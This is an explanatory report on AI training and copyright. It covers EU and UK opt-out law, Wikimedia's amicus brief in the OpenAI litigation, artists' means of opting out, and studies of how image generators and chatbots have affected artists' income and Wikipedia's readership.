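EU law allows AI training by default and lets rights holders opt out. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can withdraw this permission by expressly reserving their rights. For online works, they must do this in an appropriate way, such as a form that software can read. Research organisations, libraries and museums that mine works for scientific research may ignore the reservation.

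While building its index of images, LAION downloaded a photograph by the German photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms barred automated programs, but in ordinary sentences rather than a machine-readable notice. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against Kneschke in his case against LAION, partly because nobody had shown that software in 2021 could have understood such sentences as a reservation of rights. The court allowed a further appeal. Kneschke couldn't have added a machine-readable notice himself, because the website wasn't his.

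In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society, holding that the exception doesn't cover a model that has memorised song lyrics and can reproduce them.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep a policy for finding and obeying these reservations, wherever they train the models. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to obeying robots.txt files. In December 2025 the European Commission began consulting on which other machine-readable objections they should recognise.

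No change to the exception has taken effect in 2026. In March the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for payment to creators and more transparency about training data. The Commission is due to review the directive from June 2026 onwards, and any amendment would have to go through the full legislative process.

UK law is stricter on paper, allowing text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. The government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's in December 2024, met fierce opposition from musicians, artists and publishers, and said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. But companies can train abroad. In a London case, Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished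 model was itself an illegal copy. Getty later won permission to appeal on that point.

### What Wikimedia asked the New York court to do

Anyone may ask a US court for permission to file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who isn't a party to the case. By Albanese's count, 26 of the first 52 amicus briefs in the OpenAI litigation supported the publishers and authors, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral. The Wikimedia Foundation asked to file one of the neutral briefs on 29 October 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved 56 briefs on 6 November, including Wikimedia's.

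According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the Foundation argues that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a copyright "use" at all, and says that training a model on the copied text is probably fair use. In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot searches the web for a user's question, copies passages from the pages it finds and builds its answer from them. The Foundation thinks this is probably not fair use, so the chatbot would have to follow each page's licence. For a Wikipedia article, that means credit and share-alike.

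| What the company does | OpenAI and Microsoft | Wikimedia Foundation | Publishers suing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the page | Fair use | Not a copyright "use" | Infringement |
| Trains a model on it | Fair use | Probably fair use | Infringement |
| Fetches it and reproduces it in an answer | Not infringement | Probably not fair use | Infringement |

The Foundation's reasons are partly practical. Editors already use language models to spot vandalism and plagiarism. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion by Brokering AI Copyright* (Wright, 2026) quotes the brief as saying it would be "contrary to the purposes of copyright law" to block such tools by declaring all model development unfair. The Foundation also warns, in a post quoted in *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* (Gillis, 2026), that blanket fair use could lead to a more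 closed web. Wikipedia's editors need newspapers and journals they can read and cite.

If the court agreed, editors would gain credit, but each would get little, because reusers can normally credit a Wikipedia article by linking to it, and the editors' names are one click further on, in its page history. Some answers wouldn't need a link, because copyright doesn't cover bare facts. A chatbot could give the corrected date in its own words without owing the editor anything.

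Editors would receive no money, and the Foundation didn't ask for any. It could keep selling access through Wikimedia Enterprise whichever way Stein ruled.

Winning the argument would also not guarantee that companies complied. *Commons Captured* (2026), a draft book on Wikipedia and AI, reports that Foundation executives acknowledged in April 2024 that most of their paying customers were "not compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules". The Foundation can complain to its customers or stop serving them, but an individual editor would have to bring a copyright claim over a few sentences.

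By contrast, the Copyright Alliance (2026), whose members range from individual artists to large media companies, told Stein that AI training is not transformative and that a healthy market for training licences already exists. Its members want the right to refuse at the training stage, because that is where they can charge. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds also backed the publishers. But Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work widely read, supported OpenAI, as did two library associations and Midjourney, which the artists are suing in California.

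Wikimedia's compromise would do little for illustrators. An image generator usually learns from millions of pictures and makes new ones, rather than fetching an existing picture to show the user. Nearly all of what illustrators object to therefore happens during training, which the Foundation would allow. The compromise suits an encyclopaedia better because chatbots look up its pages and repeat them.

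### Licence signals for open works

The version of CC Signals that Creative Commons published in June 2025 had four signals, which whoever looks after a collection could attach to it:

- **Credit:** the AI developer should give suitable credit for the collection.
- **Direct contribution:** the developer should support the people who maintain the collection, with money or in kind.
- **Ecosystem contribution:** the developer should support the wider community that the collection comes from.
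- **Open:** the developer should make the resulting AI system open as well.

Two of the signals mention money, but neither sets a price. The developer is supposed to decide in good faith what it can reasonably give. The money would go to whoever maintains the collection, such as an archive or a foundation, not to the people who wrote its contents.

Signals of this kind are requests that software can read. Where the law requires permission for AI training, a signal could state the terms on which the owner grants it. Where training is fair use, a developer can legally ignore the signal, and its only reasons to comply are reputation and the wish to keep the commons going. Creative Commons accepts this and compares signals to social norms. Norms work in some settings, such as scholarship, where people cite each other without any threat of lawsuits. But scholars know each other and review each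 other's work, while a crawler's operator may never have heard of the archive it is copying.

Because open licences are irrevocable, a signal works best on new material, or as a polite request about old material.

### Following an opt-out

Suppose an illustrator has 200 pictures on her own website and has posted many of them on DeviantArt and Instagram. She doesn't want any AI company to train on them.

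An artist who wants to keep her pictures out of AI training can start by editing her website's robots.txt file. There she lists the crawlers she wants to refuse by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and CCBot, which belongs to the web archive Common Crawl. She has to know each name, so her list will miss crawlers launched since she last updated it. If she built the site with a hosted portfolio service, she may not be able to edit the file at all. Compliance is also voluntary, so a crawler can ignore the file and copy the pictures anyway.

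Next she tries a registry, Have I Been Trained?, run by a company called Spawning. Artists can search the LAION image index there for their work and mark it as off limits. Stability AI said in December 2022 that it would respect those requests when training the next version of Stable Diffusion, but a developer that never checks the registry won't know about them. Other companies have set up their own procedures. The form OpenAI offered artists in 2023 asked them to submit their pictures one at a time, so she would have to fill it in 200 times. In 2024 OpenAI promised a better tool by 2025, but it missed that date.

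When DeviantArt launched its own image generator in November 2022, it assumed that members allowed AI companies to use their work unless they objected. After a day of furious complaints it reversed the default, and it now marks work as not for AI unless the artist chooses otherwise, though it can't make outside scrapers comply. When Meta, which owns Instagram, launched a form in 2025 for people in the EU to object to AI training on their public posts, it offered US users no equivalent.

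Even after a week of this work, she can't control every copy of her pictures. A fan has put one on Pinterest, a publisher shows her book cover on its sales page, and a blog has reposted three drawings without asking. If each picture has three such copies elsewhere, she controls one copy in four, and a developer needs only one copy to train on the picture. Her objection on Instagram covers only her own account.

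Her objection also comes too late for pictures that companies have already copied. If she has had a long career, these probably include most of the pictures that define her style.

### Asking first

Under an opt-in rule, developers could use only the work of people who had said yes. This differs from an opt-out rule mostly in how it treats people who never answer. Suppose that out of 10,000 illustrators, 1,000 hear about an opt-out and use it, 500 would say yes if someone asked, and the other 8,500 do nothing. A developer may then train on the work of 9,000 of them under opt-out, but only 500 under opt-in.

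An opt-in rule would also move the hard work from the artist to the developer. The illustrator wouldn't have to look for crawler names or reposted copies, because a picture with no recorded permission would be off limits wherever the developer found it. The developer would have to establish who owns each picture and whether the owner agreed. Reposts would still cause problems, since the fan on Pinterest might tick "yes" for a picture that isn't theirs. Clients would decide for work they had bought, so Disney could permit training on pictures that Mengert drew and would have withheld.

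The main argument against opt-in is that a developer using LAION's index would have to discard most of it or spend heavily on tracing owners, because hardly any entries carry licence information. An opt-in rule would also exclude a great deal of work by hobbyists who wouldn't have minded its use but never saw the request.

The strength of this objection depends on whose work is at stake. Where people make their living from the work, the silent 8,500 include many who would be harmed and haven't heard about the opt-out, so it seems fairer to make the developer ask. An opt-in rule also gives all of them a real power to refuse, which they need to negotiate a price, while an opt-out gives it only to the best informed. Asking Wikipedia editors again would change little, because they have all already agreed to reuse of their text. Hobby photographs without an open licence fall in between, and for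 those a well-publicised opt-out that covered reposts might be good enough, though nobody has built one yet.

### How asking changes the data

Asking for consent can also affect what the developer gets. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which a player decides whether to accept someone's offer to split a sum of money. In the usual version, rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so people who turn down an unfair split give up money to make a point. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI system for future participants, and told others nothing about AI.

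The first experiment varied whether participants could choose to take part in the training and whether they could read about how the training would use their decisions. Most participants opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the AI, while those who did read rejected more unfair offers. The second experiment compared a brief explanation with a detailed one and found similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

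Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data they produce only when they engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read it, so part of the difference between those who did and those who didn't may come from the kind of people who read such notices. Participants may also have hoped to teach the AI to be fair, a motive that doesn't obviously apply to someone sharing a photograph of a harbour.

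The finding that most people agreed without reading is a reason to doubt consent notices. Few Wikipedia editors have probably thought about the notice in the edit box since their first edit, so their permission, though legally sound, is weak evidence of what they think about AI companies.

Illustrators would mostly be deciding about pictures they have already finished, so asking for their consent could change which pictures a developer gets but not the pictures themselves. If the artists with the most recognisable styles refuse most often, because they have the most to lose from imitation, a model trained only on willing artists' work would be worst at the styles that users now ask for by name.

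## What image generators have done to artists' work and income

Artists who make a living selling their pictures can lose income when a model trained on those pictures supplies similar ones to people who used to buy from them. Nobody pays Wikipedia editors for their edits, so they lose no income when a chatbot repeats a date they corrected.

A journalist who needs a picture of an annoyed driver at a petrol station could license one from a stock-image marketplace or type a description into an image generator. On the marketplace studied in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), the photographer gets a third of the price, so if the journalist pays $30 a month for ten pictures, each picture earns its photographer about a dollar. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) reports that DreamUp, the generator on the gallery site DeviantArt, cost less than 10 cents a prompt and made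 three pictures in a minute.

But artists don't necessarily lose work or income to image generators. Some use them to work faster. Cheap generated pictures may also attract new customers to a site, and some of those customers may then buy from human artists. Researchers have tried to measure whether the gains or the losses are larger.

### How researchers estimate the effect

Comparing artists' work before and after a generator appears cannot isolate the generator's effect, because other things change at the same time. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) gives the example of demand for anime pictures, which might shift in October because students have started a new term. Researchers also cannot run a proper experiment by releasing a generator to half of a market.

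Most of the studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar, less affected group. Suppose illustrators on a website got 100 commissions a month before a generator's launch and 80 afterwards, while sculptors on the same site fell from 100 to 95. Judging by the sculptors, the illustrators would have lost 5 commissions anyway, so the method attributes the other 15 lost commissions to the generator.

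This works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the generator. Researchers check whether they did in earlier months, and a match makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it. The generator also has to leave the comparison group largely unaffected. If sculptors lost work to it too, the estimate of 15 would be too low. If customers spent the money they saved on illustrations on sculptures, it would be too high.

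### What artists post

Pixiv is a Japanese website for pictures in the style of anime and manga (Japanese animation and comics). In October 2022 a US company launched NovelAI's image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion that was unusually good at this style. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares Pixiv's illustrators with its comic artists. A comic's characters need to look the same in every panel, and the generator couldn't keep them consistent. In November 2022 about 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics.

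The data covered about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had risen and fallen together in the months before it. Afterwards, illustrators posted 10.1 per cent fewer works than they would have if they had kept pace with the comic artists. Fewer than one in 200 of them switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Newcomers posted almost 90 per cent of the AI pictures. New illustrators who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

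Most people on Pixiv seem to post as a pastime. Only 2.3 per cent of the illustrators linked to a commercial website, such as the subscription service Patreon, in more than half of their posts. These commercial illustrators didn't cut back more than other illustrators did. Their uploads fell by 14.3 per cent relative to those of commercial comic artists, while other illustrators' uploads fell by 9.4 per cent relative to those of other comic artists. But commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12 per cent relative to those of other comic artists, so commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6 per cent better than those of other illustrators.

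The evidence on attention is more worrying for artists who sell their work. Bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32 per cent after the launch, relative to comics. Illustrators on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into subscribers or clients, so fewer bookmarks probably mean fewer sales later, although Kim and colleagues did not observe sales. The drop was larger for pictures based on franchises with more AI pictures, which suggests viewers were moving to the AI versions. Illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI pictures began drawing characters from a wider range of franchises.

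The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the less prolific half increased theirs by about 7 per cent. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists were using AI for sketches or details.

Some of the fall in uploads on DeviantArt was a protest against the site's original opt-out default, which came in with DreamUp in November 2022. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 artists who make physical things such as jewellery and dolls. None of them used AI, and all had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work. After DreamUp launched, the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works relative to the craft artists. A different statistical method gave a fall of 12 per cent, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

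Lin then looked at 1,467 of these artists who also had professional accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted 24 per cent less on DeviantArt but showed no clear change on Instagram, so they seem to have made as much art as before but kept some of it off DeviantArt. Lin also cites research on LOFTER, a Chinese site where artists published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works after it introduced a generator. Publishing did not return to its old level when the site removed the generator, so lost trust seems a likelier cause of the drop than competition.

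A fall in uploads is therefore weak evidence of a fall in income. The DeviantArt artists may have lost nothing, or they may have lost some commissions because fewer clients saw their work. Some of the fall on Pixiv could also be due to artists hiding their work, but that wouldn't explain why the remaining pictures received fewer bookmarks.

### What customers buy

Sales are closer to income than uploads are. In December 2022 the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied began accepting AI pictures, provided that sellers labelled them. For legal reasons it continued to bar them from "editorial" pictures, which show real brands or accompany news. This gave the researchers a comparison group. They followed 1,841 search terms, of which 395 were brands such as Starbucks and the rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball". The marketplace charges the same for every picture, so any effect had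 to appear in quantities. Goldberg presented updated results in May 2026 in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026):

| Change after AI pictures arrived | Whole market | Human-made pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

For every 100 pictures the market would have sold without AI-generated ones, it sold about 182, of which roughly 72 were human-made and 110 AI-generated. There were about four AI sales for each human sale lost, so most AI sales on this marketplace did not replace a human-made picture, and customers had more pictures to choose from. But the artists who didn't use AI lost more than a quarter of their sales.

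Some of the people selling AI pictures had previously sold their own, so they account for part of the 28 per cent. The sales figures are also indirect, because in the 2025 version of the study Goldberg and Lam could see only whether each picture had ever sold. They think the quality of human-made pictures rose because weaker sellers left. Human artists kept more of the market in pictures of people than in other subjects. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which may be hard to provide for AI pictures. Production of pictures on niche subjects moved almost entirely to AI.

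Freelance commissions are closer still to what Kelly McKernan describes losing. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied job posts on a large freelancing platform and found that posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT's release, relative to jobs that need manual skills. The data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. The version published in *Management Science* adds that freelancers faced more competition for the remaining jobs. The estimates count jobs offered, so they don't show how much freelancers earned.

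Results from a Chinese commission website look much better for artists. In October 2022 hackers stole NovelAI's image model and released it for anyone to download, and it spread quickly in China, where people had found foreign generators hard to use. Zhang and colleagues used about 197,000 order records from the whole site to compare orders for anime characters with orders for wallpapers, which the model couldn't make. They report that the average price of a character picture fell by 64 per cent, while the number of orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent.

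Those numbers fit together if they are changes in logarithms, a common unit in this kind of analysis, but not if they are percentages. If the price fell by 64 per cent and orders rose by 121 per cent, revenue would fall by about a fifth. Converted from logarithms to percentages, the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders rose by about 235 per cent and revenue rose by about 75 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found that revenue grew, mostly because individuals placed more cheap personal orders, while commercial orders stayed roughly stable. Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders after it, so as a group they earned more in total. But they were also filling more than three times as many orders at about half the price each, so they were earning less per hour unless the generator roughly halved the time each picture took. The data ends in February 2023, only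 a few months after the leak.

### What artists earn

Each of these studies covers one website. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, used government data from 2017 to 2024 to see whether American artists as a whole earned less. One dataset covers payroll jobs, and the other, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, also includes freelancers. He compared artistic occupations in which AI could do or help with many tasks to occupations in which it could do or help with few.

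He found no clear fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were slightly positive. In the Census data, earnings in exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, and part of the gain disappeared in 2024. The employment results were more mixed, and in some versions of the analysis exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023. Hours worked rose more clearly, starting in 2022, and stayed higher through 2024. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain much of that year's rise. If artists worked longer for about the same money, their hourly earnings fell.

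The study provides much less evidence about image generators than about AI in general, because its exposure index measures what language models can do. Makridis lists some of the scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. Music directors and composers score highest, at about 0.70, though image generators don't threaten their work. Special effects artists and animators score about 0.54, and craft artists about 0.27. Image generators could take a great deal of work from illustrators without this showing in the study's results, as long as other exposed occupations were doing well.

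The Census survey also generally records people under their main job. An illustrator who loses most of her clients and becomes a full-time teacher is counted as a teacher, so her lost income no longer lowers the average for artists. McKernan went back to teaching partly because their art income had fallen.

In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis calls his results "somewhat positive" but notes that they are highly uncertain statistically and cover an early period. He also writes, in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Association for Cultural Economics International), that the lack of a general collapse in earnings doesn't mean nobody is losing work. He expects damage to show up in hiring, contracts and bargaining before it reaches pay. His results are good evidence that artists' average earnings had not collapsed by 2024, but they can't rule out a sharp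 fall for illustrators.

### What artists report

The Association of Photographers, a UK trade body, surveyed its roughly 3,000 members in January 2026. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 replied and 58 per cent of them said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The figure was 30 per cent in September 2024, according to 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*.

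Members who had lost work had more reason to reply. If none of the 2,400 who did not reply had lost work, the share across the whole association would be about 12 per cent. The true share is probably between 12 and 58 per cent, and even the low end would mean that several hundred photographers have lost work.

The respondents estimated that they lost an average of £34,900 a year, but they also said that their income had risen by 10 per cent in a year. Both can be true because the estimated loss depends entirely on what respondents believe they would have earned without AI. For example, a photographer whose income rose from £50,000 to £55,000 may believe it would otherwise have reached £90,000. The average may also combine large losses for some members with gains for others.

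PetaPixel reports the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", but £1,012 million is about $1.4 billion. That can't be the loss of the association's own members, because 3,000 people losing £34,900 each would lose about £105 million. It matches the loss of 29,000 people at that rate, which is 58 per cent of 50,000, so somebody probably scaled the survey up to a whole profession of about 50,000 photographers. The association's own *Brave New World?* (2026) states that "income is down by 142%", which is impossible. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* explains that 142 per cent is the increase in reported losses, which matches a rise from £14,400 a year earlier to £34,900. Any total is unreliable, because it applies the estimates of people who chose to reply to people who didn't.

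Other surveys give a similarly wide range. A third of illustrators have lost commissions to AI, according to a report by five British creators' groups cited in MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026). In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12 per cent reported losing income. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because losing one commission is much more common than ending the year with less money.

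Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. They checked portfolios or other evidence for the 343 they had recruited online. Three-quarters of those who answered a question about their livelihood lived mainly on their art. Of the respondents, 54 per cent said AI had reduced their income and 43 per cent were neutral, while 61 per cent reported disruption to their employment or business. One had been fired, and another said AI art had brought in more customers because people wanted handmade work.

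Checking portfolios proves that the respondents were artists, but not that they were typical. Jiang, who is also an illustrator, recruited largely through his own social network, and the invitation mentioned effects on the workplace. The researchers acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Their respondents were clearly quite different from those in the Gallup surveys that Makridis used. In their sample, 85 per cent never used generative AI in their work, while about one in four employees in artistic occupations in the Gallup surveys used AI frequently.

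### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose an illustrator earns a tenth of her income from stock pictures. If her stock sales fall by 28 per cent, her total income falls by less than 3 per cent, which she might not notice and which would not show up in national statistics. A photographer who earns all his income from stock sales would lose 28 per cent of it.

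Averages also hide which artists are losing income. If 100 artists earn the same amount, and 20 lose half their income while the other 80 gain an eighth, the average doesn't change. Makridis could therefore be right about the average while a survey correctly finds many people in serious trouble. The Pixiv results show this kind of split, with prolific illustrators posting less and occasional ones posting more.

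Most of the platform studies end in 2023 or soon after, and the earnings data ends in 2024. Generators have improved a lot since then. They now keep characters much more consistent from one picture to the next, so comic artists would make a poor comparison group today. The surveys are more recent, which may partly explain their gloomier results, but they are the weakest evidence on how many artists are affected.

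The best-supported conclusion is that image generators took sales and jobs from human artists in some markets, particularly stock pictures and small online commissions. Nobody has shown how much a typical illustrator has lost. Tax records that follow the same illustrators from before 2022, including those who have since changed jobs, would help.

### Payment for data and compensation for lost work

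Even if an illustrator could prove how much she had lost, that wouldn't prove the use of her own pictures caused it.

Suppose an artist would be earning £30,000 a year if image generators didn't exist, and earns £22,000 because they do. A developer trained its generator on 200 of her pictures along with hundreds of millions of others. If the developer had left hers out, the generator would be almost exactly as good, her clients would have made the same choices, and she would still be earning about £22,000. Generators have cost her £8,000 a year, but the use of her 200 pictures accounts for almost none of that loss.

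A nurse who posts photographs of harbours for fun may have 200 pictures in the same training set and lose no income, because she never sold her photographs. Her pictures helped the developer about as much as the illustrator's did.

Payment for data and compensation for lost work are different claims. An illustrator's claim to payment for data rests on a company having used her work, so she has to show that her pictures were in the training set, and somebody has to decide what they were worth. A claim to compensation rests on her income having fallen, so she has to show what she used to earn and how much of the fall was due to AI. She can make that claim even if no developer ever copied her work.

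Artists who refuse to let companies train on their work can still lose clients to image generators. An illustrator who never uploaded anything to Adobe's stock library, for example, can lose clients to Firefly, Adobe's image generator. Under an opt-in rule, developers could build a generator from the work of artists who agreed, and those who refused would have to compete with it. Asking permission gives artists control over their own pictures but doesn't protect their market. If licence fees persuaded more artists to agree, the fees could even speed up the loss of work for everyone else.

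The two claims are closer when a model imitates one person. The student who copied Hollie Mengert's style needed 32 of her drawings, so if she had lost a commission to his model, her own drawings would have caused the loss. McKernan's case is somewhere in between. Without their pictures and the captions with their name, Midjourney might not have linked the name to a style. But it could still have produced watercolour book covers, and some publishers might have been satisfied with those.

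Illustrators as a group can say that their pictures made competition from image generators possible, though hardly any of them could say so individually. If developers had left every illustration out of the training data, their generators would be far worse at illustrating and would take much less work from illustrators. This is a good reason for illustrators to negotiate as a group. The argument is weaker where a developer could have made do with pictures that are out of copyright, or paid a few hundred artists to draw new ones.

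The main argument against compensating artists for lost work is that people don't usually owe money to the competitors they outdo. Makridis mentions that photography reduced the demand for painted portraits, and photographers owed the painters nothing for that. Unlike cameras, image generators were built from artists' work. That is a reason to pay artists for their data, but it doesn't help an illustrator whose pictures no developer used. Her claim to compensation has to rest on something else, such as the speed of the change, or the idea that people who gain from a new technology should share some of the gains with those it harms.

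Goldberg and Lam blur the distinction between losing work to AI and contributing to its training when they say their findings may support some compensation for the owners of pictures used in training. They found that AI pictures take sales from human-made ones. This is evidence that artists have lost work, including artists whose pictures were never in a training set, but it doesn't show what any particular picture contributed to a model.

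Under US copyright law, Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta* would let illustrators use evidence of lost commissions to challenge training on their pictures. But any damages would go to the copyright owners of the pictures the company copied, which for some of Mengert's drawings would be Disney. An illustrator who had kept all her work offline would receive nothing, even if she had lost clients.

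British photographers seem more interested in being paid for past copying than in selling licences. In the Association of Photographers' survey, 98.4 per cent wanted compensation for past infringement by AI companies, while 89.9 per cent had no interest in licensing their pictures for machine learning. Such compensation would reward members with large online archives, including those whose businesses are doing well, but would do little for a photographer who has just started out and can't find clients.

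## What changes for Wikipedia editors, forum contributors and open-source developers

Most people who share their work openly don't sell it, so AI can harm them without reducing their income. Occasional Wikipedia editors have no earnings at stake. People who answer questions on programming forums have a little at stake if their answers help them find work. Some open-source developers, who publish software for anyone to use and change, could lose most of their income.

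### How readers become editors

Any harm to occasional editors is slower and less direct than a lost commission. A few years ago, someone who wanted to know when a town was founded would have searched for it and opened the Wikipedia article, and might have noticed a mistake and fixed it. Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, told Wikimania (2026), the annual conference of Wikipedia's contributors, that people had become editors this way for twenty years. Now a chatbot or a summary above the search results often answers the question, so the person never sees the article, its edit button or its appeal for donations.

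Readers often don't see where an AI answer came from. Netha Hussain, a physician who edits medical articles, told the conference that her biggest problem as a volunteer was that readers no longer saw citations. She has also benefited, because AI tools now do the routine formatting that used to take up her time.

In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) estimates that about 1.5 billion people read Wikipedia each month, 7.7 million donate and 273,000 edit. If a tenth of the readers stopped coming, and donors and editors fell in proportion, Wikipedia would lose about 770,000 donors and 27,000 editors. The real loss of editors would probably be smaller, because readers who want a single fact are the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy and may be the least likely to start editing.

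### How many readers Wikipedia has lost

Human views of all the Wikipedias were 8 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and a further 11.7 per cent lower in the first five months of 2026, according to the think tank Open Future's white paper *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026). May 2026 had 12.4 billion human views, the lowest monthly total since the Wikimedia Foundation began this count in 2015.

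AI is probably not the only cause of the fall in page views. A former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board calculated in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia editors' own newspaper, that page views fell by 9 per cent between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users rose by 83 per cent. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 core articles in eight languages and found 26 per cent fewer views in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–19. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43 and 85 per cent of their views, while biographies and geography lost less than 10 per cent in half the languages. This may be because people now ask chatbots to explain concepts. But English speakers use chatbots heavily, and English lost the least of the eight languages. Villa thinks language models are probably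 the biggest cause, and also blames social media, apps and changes in Google search.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates one cause, Google's AI Overviews, which are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. The study therefore compares search visits to about 500,000 English articles with those to the German versions of the same articles.

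The average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before AI Overviews were introduced and 3,559 from May to December 2024, a fall of 15.7 per cent. Visits to the average German article fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8 per cent, without any AI Overviews. If English visits had fallen at the German rate, the average English article would have received about 3,764, and the actual figure is 5.45 per cent below that. A similar comparison with French gives 4.82 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

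The effect on people who saw an AI Overview was probably larger, since only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed the summaries for only some searches. But the German figures show that most of the fall in English visits over those months had other causes. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

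Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, tested whether articles lose more readers when ChatGPT can write similar ones. They had GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, write an encyclopaedia article for each of 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They scored each result's similarity to the real article, then compared the more similar half with the less similar half in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch.

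Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month each relative to the dissimilar ones. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among articles more than ten months old, the effect on edits was close to zero.

The similar articles lost activity only relative to the dissimilar ones, which gained while activity on the similar ones barely changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so articles about later events probably fell mostly into the dissimilar half. If interest in recent events rose in 2023, the results would look much the same even if ChatGPT had taken no readers.

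### Whether fewer people edit

A fall in readers would matter most to editors if it left too few people to take over from them. English Wikipedia was short of new editors long before chatbots. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), who studied nearly 25 years of its editing records, found that monthly edits to articles have fallen by about 55 per cent since a peak around 2007, and the number of people making them by about 69 per cent. The most active 1 per cent of editors do a growing share of the work on articles.

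Reeves and colleagues also looked for a change when ChatGPT came out. Relative to article edits, edits to Wikipedia's policy pages fell by 22 per cent almost immediately, and edits to discussions about policy fell by 25 per cent. They found no lasting change in the long-term trends. Because they used articles as the comparison group, they could not have detected a fall in article editing itself, or an equal proportional fall in every kind of editing.

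There is good evidence that AI has reduced Wikipedia's readership, but little evidence so far that it has reduced editing. Lyu and colleagues point out that editors may react more slowly than readers. No data records the people who would have become editors in 2026 if they had read a Wikipedia article in 2024.

### What crawlers cost

Wikipedia now has fewer human readers, and automated visits have become a much larger burden. Bots and crawlers produced more than 88 billion Wikipedia views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that bandwidth use has risen by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

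Serving a crawler also costs more than serving a person. People mostly want popular pages, which the Foundation can deliver quickly and cheaply because it keeps copies on servers in several parts of the world. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and the main data centres have to handle more of those requests. In an April 2025 post carried by The Signpost (2025), the Foundation said that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. By those figures, the average bot view generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average human view.

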